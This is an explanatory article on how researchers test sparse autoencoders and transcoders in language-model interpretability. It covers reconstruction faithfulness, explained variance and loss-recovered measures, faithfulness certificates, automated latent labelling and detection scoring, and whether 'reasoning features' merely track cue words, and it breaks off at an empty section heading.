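# Testing the sparse features and subnetworks extracted from neural networks

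## What sparse decomposition does and what there is to check

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained neural network apart to study how it arrives at its outputs. Sparse decomposition methods do this by splitting the activity inside the network into a very large number of pieces, only a few of which are in use on any one input. Researchers hope that each piece does one thing a person can understand. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the internal activity of the first.

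SAEs caught on after October 2023, when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied them to a very small language model and found units that responded to recognisable kinds of text, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). Within a year, OpenAI researchers had trained an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4 (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Companies still build new collections of SAEs, such as the one for Alibaba's Qwen3 models that He, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

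In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work of interpreting a network into three steps: decompose it into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. They treat every description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and they criticize the field for often skipping the testing.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

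A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, and computes the next layer's activation from it. In some parts of the network, each number in the list is the output of one neuron. Most neurons don't stand for a single property of the text. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one coherent thing monosemantic.

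The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On this hypothesis a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is Korean", and each feature gets its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. An activation $x$ is then a weighted sum of feature directions $a_1, \dots, a_M$:

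$$x \approx z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Here $z_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present, and on any given token nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ directions that are exactly at right angles, but exponentially many that are *almost* at right angles. Features that use these almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. If features are rare, few interfere at any moment, and the network can filter out the remaining noise.

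Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks that had only two dimensions to represent five features. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Sparsity also makes it possible to recover the features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. In their example, red, green and blue are at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on zero, so three features share two dimensions. A dark red (one third red, nothing else) then lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), and the point alone does not determine the colour. But if at most two of the three colours can be present at once, salmon is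 impossible and the point must be dark red. An SAE relies on the same kind of assumption for thousands or millions of features.

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others: the features might be at right angles to each other but not line up with the neurons, the network might represent them non-linearly, or it might use a compositional code that has no features. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful.

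### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a bias, which yields one score for each entry in a large dictionary. A sparsity rule $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. Each dictionary entry also has a direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by the scores that survived:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

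The dictionary entries are best called latents. Many papers call them features, which takes for granted the very thing that needs checking. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared error measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The penalty $S$ grows as the SAE uses its latents more, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity.

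Suppose a dictionary has five latents, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$, $d_4 = (0.28, 0, -0.96)$ and $d_5 = (-0.6, -0.8, 0)$, and the activation is $x = (2, 1, 0)$, which equals $2d_1 + d_2$. In this example, the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with the activation, although a real encoder learns its own weights. The scores are 2, 1, 0, 0.56 and −2. The 0.56 is interference, because latent 4 is not part of the mixture but its direction overlaps slightly with $d_1$. The sparsity rule determines what happens to this score.

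| Sparsity rule | Latent values | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2, 1, 0, 0.56, 0 | (2.16, 1, −0.54) | 0.31 |
| ReLU, all scores lowered by 0.6 | 1.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | (1.4, 0.4, 0) | 0.72 |
| TopK, keeping two | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.7 | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |

ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the false positive remains. A more negative bias removes it but also lowers the values of the two latents that should be active. Bricken and colleagues combined ReLU with an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent values, which also shrinks them. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the correct values 2 and 1 give zero error and a penalty of 1.5. The values 1.75 and 0.75 give an error of 0.125 and a penalty of 1.25, for a total of 1.375. The loss is therefore lower with the wrong magnitudes, even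 though the right latents are active.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ largest scores and needs no penalty, but $k$ is the same for every token. If the activation were $(2, 0, 0)$, TopK with $k = 2$ would still keep a second latent, the spurious latent 4. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, discards scores below it and passes scores above it through unchanged. Its penalty counts the active latents and ignores the size of their scores. The average of this count, called L0, is the standard measure of sparsity. Because the count changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to substitute an estimated gradient near each threshold.

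Real SAEs are much larger than this one. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes a layer's input and learns to produce that layer's output, again through a few active latents. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed it in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* so that researchers could trace how latents in one layer feed latents in later ones without working through every neuron in between. Other methods split the network's weights instead of its activations, because the weights carry out the computation and the activations are only its inputs and outputs.

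### Why validation is hard

Nobody has a list of the features a language model actually uses, and there is no agreed definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, which seemed too broad, and counting only properties that humans understand, which would exclude any others that networks learn. They tentatively settled on properties for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, but this definition doesn't provide a way to list the features.

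SAE training therefore optimises proxies, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*. The loss rewards compact, accurate reconstruction, which the wrong latents can also achieve. Suppose that in the example above latent 1 stands for "tree" and latent 2 for "sidewalk", and that the two always occur together in the ratio two to one. A single merged latent pointing along $(2, 1, 0)$ would reconstruct the activation perfectly and halve a penalty that counts active latents, so an SAE that merged the two true features would score better than one that found both. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

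Merging two features into one helps only if they always occur together, which is a strong condition. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a small vocabulary containing the word "sidewalktree". Once trees appear without sidewalks, speakers need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk, and the merged word no longer saves anything. Varied data therefore pushes the dictionary back towards separate features.

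Nested features are a problem even in varied data. Every pig is a mammal, so separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" would both fire on a pig. Only one needs to fire if the "pig" latent also represents the mammal part and another latent covers mammals other than pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe how this can leave a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but fails to fire on an arbitrary 5% of the tokens that do.

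An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the true features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each point in the space, which would make it a lookup table. Trained SAEs can have the same problem. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran 200 fits on synthetic data with known, partly nested features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature, where 1 would be an exact match, and no run recovered the full dictionary. The synthetic experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) showed a similar gap between reconstruction and feature recovery.

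Bricken and colleagues raise a further worry about their own method. An SAE learns from activations, which reflect the input text, so a latent could track a pattern in the data that plays no part in the network's computation. For example, text comes in different scripts whether or not the network uses that fact. They also looked for a single number to show whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory, so they used a mixture of inspection by hand, reconstruction error, how often latents fired, and toy models with known answers.

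### What it means to call a latent a feature

Calling a latent a feature makes several claims, and each needs its own evidence. The Arabic-script latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* is a good example for separating these claims, though a favourable one, since Bricken and colleagues say they picked latents that were easy to analyse.

1. The latent helps preserve the network's output. If researchers replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the network should go on predicting text about as well as before, and the latent should contribute to that.
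2. Its label describes when it fires. This has to hold in both directions. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. In the other direction it did less well: it stayed silent on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent fired.
3. Changing it changes behaviour as the label predicts. Ablating the latent, which here means setting it to zero, made the network worse at predicting Arabic tokens.
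4. Another training run would find it too. A dictionary trained on a second network, which differed from the first in its random starting point, contained a latent whose activity correlated with the original's at 0.91. That is one latent, however, and Peng and colleagues note that even SAEs differing only in their random seed learn different features.

A label may fit a latent very well even if the network makes no use of the latent, which may only reflect a pattern in the data. Ablation is informative because SAE training doesn't measure a latent's effect on the network's output. If that effect matches the label, the match did not come from the training objective.

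Researchers often go on to claim that a set of these latents, connected in a particular way, is how the network does a task. They call such a set a subnetwork or circuit. Good evidence for each latent does not establish this claim, because the set may be incomplete. An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, and the remainder may also affect the output. Some researchers include the remainder in their circuits as an "error node", so that the parts add up to the original activation, but Sharkey and colleagues object that this node contains everything the latents failed to capture. A circuit of well-labelled latents can therefore still depend heavily on an error node that has no label.

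## Whether the reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour

An SAE's latents can explain a network's behaviour only if they carry the information that the behaviour depends on. To test this, researchers run the network up to one layer, replace the activation there with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the new predictions with the original ones.

Explained variance is a cheaper measure that needs no swap. It compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

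$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always gives the average activation. It gives most weight to the directions that vary most, whether or not they carry much information. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this can be badly misleading. Many language models produce enormous values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, and these values hardly depend on the text. They can put nearly all of the variance along a single direction, which an SAE rebuilds almost exactly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction held about 99.89% of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions, which was only 0.04% of the total.

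The size of this effect varies among published SAEs. When Delisle and Tan left out the dominant direction, the unexplained share roughly doubled for the typical SAE in Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, but rose by only 2 to 5% in the first Gemma Scope, in Llama Scope and in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. Preprocessing explains some of the difference, since OpenAI first rescales every activation to the same length. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs with the dominant direction removed and added it back after reconstruction, which reduced the damage to the network's predictions by up to 44%.

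### Measuring the change in predictions

Researchers usually score the swap in one of two ways. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. KL divergence compares the whole distribution of predictions, $P$ from the original network and $Q$ from the network with the SAE in place:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

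Suppose the original network gives "tea" 50%, "coffee" 40% and "milk" 10%, and after the swap it gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the next word is "tea", the loss on that word is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42 because the probabilities of "coffee" and "milk" have changed.

A raw loss is hard to judge by itself, so many papers convert it into a score called "loss recovered", which Karvonen and colleagues define as

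$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the original network, $H^*$ the loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss when the activation is all zeros. If the original loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 10.0 and the loss with the SAE is 2.2, the score is (2.2 − 10.0)/(2.0 − 10.0), or 97.5%.

An SAE that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 scores 97.5%, but the network then gives the correct token about 18% less probability on a typical prediction. An SAE with a loss of 3.0, which cuts the probability by nearly two thirds, would still score 87.5%. The scores are high because the comparison is with zeroing the activation, which in most SAE work erases everything the network has computed so far about a token. Against a milder comparison with a loss of 4.0, the first SAE would score 90% and the second 50%.

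In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the amount of compute needed to train an ordinary language model from scratch to the same loss as the network with the SAE inserted. Their SAE with 16 million latents, inserted at one layer of GPT-4, scored 98.2% on loss recovered. Yet with the SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

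The two numbers for the same SAE differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If ten times the compute lowers the loss from 2.2 to 2.0, the SAE in the example above recovers 97.5% of the loss and 10% of the compute. The compute scale is more informative for anyone who wants to explain a capable model, because the last small reductions in loss separate a capable model from a much weaker one.

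### What the reconstruction leaves out

Gao and colleagues found signs that enlarging the dictionary will not remove all of the reconstruction error. Their curve of error against dictionary size fitted the data much better when they let it level off above zero. They suggested that activations might contain some structure other than sparse features, or even plain noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ using released SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error and tested it on held-out activations. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, whereas it would have predicted none if the error were noise unrelated to the activation. They could predict 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's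 squared length. Large and small SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

So a good part of the error is structured. The SAE's reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this alone doesn't explain the structure. If the SAE got the direction right and only the length wrong, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, whereas Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

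In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries with the same L0 shrank the part of the error that the linear map could predict but left the unpredictable part roughly constant, so increasing dictionary size alone may not fix the problem. Choosing the active latents with a better search procedure reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These are small differences from a single starting SAE, so they are weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind. The swap test gave clearer evidence that the unpredictable part matters to the network, because both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

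Structured error could do more harm than random error of the same size. In early 2024, interpretability researchers reported that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed this result but questioned the comparison, because real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A step in a uniformly random direction mostly moves the activation in ways that real activations barely vary, and the network responds weakly to such steps.

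They therefore took steps along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or artificial ones with matching statistics. They left out the activation under test because subtracting it is itself unusually disruptive. Compared with these steps, the SAE's error was generally no longer exceptional. At layer 6 the KL divergences were nearly equal, although the match varied considerably from layer to layer. SAE error is therefore about as harmful as a typical change of the same size in directions the network uses, which means it is neither specially defective nor harmless noise.

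### A certificate for SAE faithfulness

A swap test measures the loss only on the text the researchers used. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a guarantee that extends to all text from the same source. They insert the SAE's reconstruction at one layer, treat the resulting network as a proxy for the original, and ask whether measurements on the proxy can put a useful upper limit on the original's average loss.

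The procedure starts with a calibration text of 2.24 million tokens. Every latent that is among the 64 most active on any calibration token goes into a pool $G$, and the proxy $h_G$ may use only latents from that pool. On separate test sequences of 32 tokens, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure three quantities, which give the bound

$$R(M) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h_G) + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \text{sampling margin}$$

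$R(M)$ is the original network's true average loss. $\hat{R}(h_G)$ is the proxy's measured loss, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original network and the network with the unrestricted SAE. $\hat{\eta}$ is the fraction of test sequences that require a latent outside the pool. The loss on each such sequence could be off by at most $\Delta$, the largest possible gap between two losses. The framework makes this gap finite by averaging every prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The sampling margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of test sequences.

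The bound holds with 95% probability if the test sequences are drawn independently from one source and the network, the SAE and the pool were all fixed before the draw. For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, with 10,000 test sequences, the terms are 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, which add up to about 7.9 bits.

This is a weak bound on the network's loss. The measured loss, with the same mixing, is 5.3 bits, and a standard bound that ignores the SAE gives 5.5. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and say that the certificate is meant to show whether the SAE keeps enough predictive information to support any informative bound. They count a bound as informative if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. This baseline is very easy to beat, like zero-ablation. The certificate is strict in one respect, though, because the damage done by the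 SAE counts twice, in the proxy's loss and in $\hat{\epsilon}$.

All three networks in the main experiment passed, even with a stricter version of the bound whose sampling margin covers every possible pool of the same size. GPT-2 Small needed 2,000 test sequences (13.96 bits, against 15.62 for a uniform guess), Gemma-2B needed 3,008 (16.91 against 17.97) and Llama-3-8B needed 5,008 (16.46 against 16.97). The choice of layer made a large difference in Llama-3-8B. In the table below, the lowest possible bound is the bound with unlimited test data, and the last column uses the stricter version.

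| Layer | Proxy loss (bits) | Same top prediction as the original | Lowest possible bound (bits) | Test sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 0.8% | 26.29 | never passes |
| 8 | 15.15 | 0.0% | 25.24 | never passes |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 19.32 | never passes |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | 17.05 | never passes |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 10.72 | 150,000 |
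| 28 | 7.84 | 49.6% | 10.55 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 | 10,000 |

A certificate shows that an SAE isn't useless, but not that it is good. Even at layer 30, where the certificate is strongest, the SAE changes the network's top prediction on a third of tokens. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, falls from 63.4% to 58.2% with the SAE at layer 30, and to 27.3% with the one at layer 4. Guessing would score 25%.

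Early layers do worse because their reconstructions are less accurate and later layers amplify the error. This pattern is not general, since results for GPT-2 Small varied much less with depth. The Llama results may also understate what the SAEs can do, because the SAEs normally use 192 active latents and the experiments allowed only 64. At layer 30, allowing 128 cut the number of test sequences needed to about 1,000.

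Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran two further experiments to test what the certificate depends on. In the first, they shuffled the latents, so that each value went to the wrong dictionary direction while the number and size of the values stayed the same. The loss gap grew substantially in all three networks, so the particular directions matter, not just the sparsity. They point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret would fail the same way. In the second, they changed the text but kept the pool. The certificates remained informative when they replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, but not when all the tokens were random.

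### Why matching the output is not enough

A reconstruction that loses much of the network's behaviour cannot support a full explanation of it, so Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary. They also call it insufficient, and in the earlier synthetic experiments SAEs did reconstruct well without recovering the true features. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts at several levels at once, reconstructed activations somewhat less well than the best alternatives but kept separate concepts apart better. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a network for astronomy. One SAE left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained, but across 15 SAEs, reconstruction quality did not predict which ones would be good for steering, which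 means pushing the network's output in a chosen direction.

A more basic problem is that a replacement can match the network's output without computing it the same way. This applies most directly to transcoders, because a transcoder replaces a layer's computation, while an SAE leaves the computing to the network's own layers. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the situation to sorting, where many different algorithms put a list in the same order, so you can't tell from the sorted list which one was used.

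Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input number separately. A transcoder can copy it exactly with two latents per number, one for positive values and one for negative values, and it learned this solution when trained on varied data. Olah then made about 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The faithful solution needs three active latents for this input. The transcoder instead learned one latent that activated on the whole pattern and produced the whole output, while the ordinary latents changed so that they stayed inactive. This gives the right output with a lower sparsity penalty, but nothing in the original layer corresponds to the new latent.

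In the original layer, a small change to the second input affects only the second output. In the transcoder, the same change also affects the first and third outputs, because it alters how strongly the memorised latent fires. Olah therefore added a training penalty that applies whenever the transcoder's output responds to small input changes differently from the layer's. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised latent, although some of the ordinary latents remained slightly off. Olah presents this work as preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be the right target in real networks, where superposition would blur the responses.

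A reconstruction can also match a network's output but get the number of steps in the computation wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines transcoders whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later layers at once. In a small network built to evaluate a logical formula, where the true steps were known, such a transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Its explanation matched the network's behaviour but left out the intermediate steps, which a researcher would need to see to tell whether a network worked out an answer or looked it up.

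## Whether a feature fires for what its label says

Reconstruction tests measure an SAE's latents as a group. To use one latent in an explanation, a researcher also has to know what it responds to. The main evidence is the texts on which it fires. Even a small SAE has thousands of latents, so researchers have one language model write a label for each latent and another test the label.

### Writing and scoring labels

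Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source pipeline for labeling latents and testing the labels, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran language models on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens marked to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it what the excerpts had in common. Labeling a million latents this way costs about $200. Testing the labels costs far more, because a second model has to predict from each label which new texts activate the latent.

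In detection scoring, the second model reads a whole text and predicts whether it activates the latent. If half of the texts do, guessing scores 50%. Fuzzing applies the same test to single tokens. The model reads a text with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent activates on those tokens.

In simulation scoring, the second model predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted strengths $p_t$ and the actual strengths $a_t$:

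$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Perfect predictions score 1 and random ones average 0. Simulation costs at least five times as much as detection, so researchers usually run it on only a few texts per latent.

Intruder detection tests a latent without using a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people or language models four texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and asked them to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model and were right 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.85, although they were generally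 a little lower.

A detection score can look better than it is if the chance level is overlooked. In the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, the detection test for each latent has 10 random texts and 4 activating ones, so a model that always answers "no" scores 71%. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an average of 84% on one of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which is just under 12 correct answers out of 14, compared with 10 for always answering "no". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that partly random SAEs score almost as well as trained ones.

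### How the test texts change the score

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a latent that fires on "return", "retreat", "circle back" and "regression". Suppose its strongest activations are all on the word "return", so a model given only those texts writes the label "the word 'return'". Suppose also that half of the texts that activate the latent contain the word, and so do 2% of inactive texts, in phrases like "tax return".

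Precision and recall measure how well the label predicts when the latent activates. Precision is the share of texts matching the label that activate the latent. Recall is the share of activating texts that match the label.

| Test texts | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strongest activating, 100 random inactive | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| 100 activating of all strengths, 100 random inactive | 96% | 50% | 74% |
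| 100 activating of all strengths, 100 inactive chosen to be similar (40 contain "return") | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| 100,000 ordinary texts, of which 100 activate the latent | 2% | 50% | 98% |

Every row uses the same latent and label. Precision drops sharply in the last row because inactive texts are so common that even a 2% error rate on them produces about 2,000 false positives, against 50 true positives. Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, since always answering "no" would score 99.9%.

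Paulo and colleagues found the problem with weak activations in real SAEs. They tested labels on ten texts from each tenth of a latent's activation range. Labels written from only the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive texts, but they missed more weak activations than labels written from examples of all strengths. Some of the labels written from all strengths were too broad to be useful, though.

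Weak activations may also differ in meaning from strong ones. Paulo and Belrose ran a version of the intruder test in which all five texts activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength from the others. If most latents only marked whether a property was present, the odd text would be very hard to find. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51% of the time. Many latents must therefore either measure the degree of a property or respond to something else when they fire weakly.

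The choice of inactive texts matters just as much. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore the possibility that a latent responds to several unrelated things. They tested labels on inactive sentences that closely resemble the activating ones and found biases in existing labelling methods. To improve a label, they split it into components and revise it repeatedly, following a tree of alternatives. Delisle and Tan also include harder inactive texts in their tests, using texts that activate a different latent with a similar direction.

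Close negatives are a harder test because many labels fit the same positive examples. If every strongly activating text is a worked maths solution that begins "First, I need to", then "mathematical reasoning" and "the phrase 'First, I need to'" fit equally well, and more texts of the same kind won't help. Telling the labels apart requires a text that fits only one of them, such as a recipe that begins with the phrase or a proof that doesn't. Random web text rarely contains such cases, so someone has to look for them or write them.

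### Starting from a known concept

In the tests so far, researchers start with a latent and look for a concept that fits it. They can also use k-sparse probing, which starts with a concept, such as "this text is in French", and tests whether one or a few latents can identify it. Here $k$ is the number of latents allowed.

Karvonen and colleagues use 4,000 training texts for each concept, some with the concept and some without. They average every latent's activation over each text and keep the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between the two groups. They then fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those $k$ values into a probability that the concept is present, and test it on 1,000 new texts. They repeat this for 35 tasks covering languages, professions, programming languages, news topics and product reviews.

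If one latent alone gives high accuracy, it closely tracks the concept, but if accuracy rises a lot with more latents, the SAE has split the concept among them. On the Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin measured 72% with one latent and 85% with five. A newer version of the benchmark, with 113 datasets, gave 76% and 80%, and it was the most reliable of the benchmarks Chanin audited.

A low score for a single latent doesn't always mean that the SAE has failed. Chanin suggests that a network might represent "the letter L" as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. A more specific latent may also fire instead in some cases, as in the earlier example of pigs and mammals. A high score doesn't prove that the latent represents the concept, either. A latent that fires on the word "le" would detect French well, and the probe would not distinguish it from a latent that represents French.

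### Latents for "reasoning"

Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing each latent's activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on other text, then selecting the latents with the largest difference. But step-by-step solutions contain words like "wait" and "let" unusually often. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the selected latents respond to reasoning or to words that often accompany it.

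They begin with a theoretical argument that sparsity favours the words. They model an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything else about the reasoning. It differs from passage to passage, varies randomly across $m$ other directions and has an average squared length of 1. Under an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best sparse code shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and drops those that were smaller than that. The cue is a single large coefficient, so it survives. The rest consists of many coefficients of typical size $b/\sqrt{m}$, and when $m$ is large nearly all of them disappear. The average squared length of what remains is at most

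$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 80% of its size. If the rest covers 100 directions, at most 5.4% of its squared length remains, and if it covers 400, less than 0.01% remains. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

The argument holds even if the SAE has a perfect dictionary. However, it assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own apart from the cue, which is close to the point in dispute. Ma and colleagues describe the model as simplified and use it to motivate their experiments.

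#### Inserting tokens

The experiments cover 22 configurations, which combine six language models with different layers, two collections of reasoning text and three ways of ranking latents. The main ranking uses Cohen's $d$, the difference between a latent's average activation on reasoning text and on ordinary web text, divided by the pooled standard deviation. Ma and colleagues took up to 100 top-ranked latents from each configuration.

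For each latent, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary texts of 64 tokens each. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or inserting two common word pairs, and kept the one with the largest effect. They again measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, this time comparing the altered texts with unaltered ones.

| Configurations | Latents with at least a small effect ($d \ge 0.2$) | Latents with a large effect ($d \ge 0.8$) |
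|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill (14) | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2) | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B (4) | 43–56% | 1–8% |
| Gemma 3 4B with other rankings (2) | 95–96% | 59–65% |

The main result, that inserting a few tokens activates 45–90% of the candidates, comes from the first row and includes small effects. At $d = 0.2$, the average activation shifts by only a fifth of a standard deviation, and activations on altered and unaltered texts still mostly overlap. The evidence that words drive these latents is therefore strong for Gemma 3 and much weaker for Gemma 2.

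Averages can also exaggerate the effect of inserting tokens. In one Gemma 3 12B configuration, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 that Ma and colleagues measured on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

#### Counterexamples written by a language model

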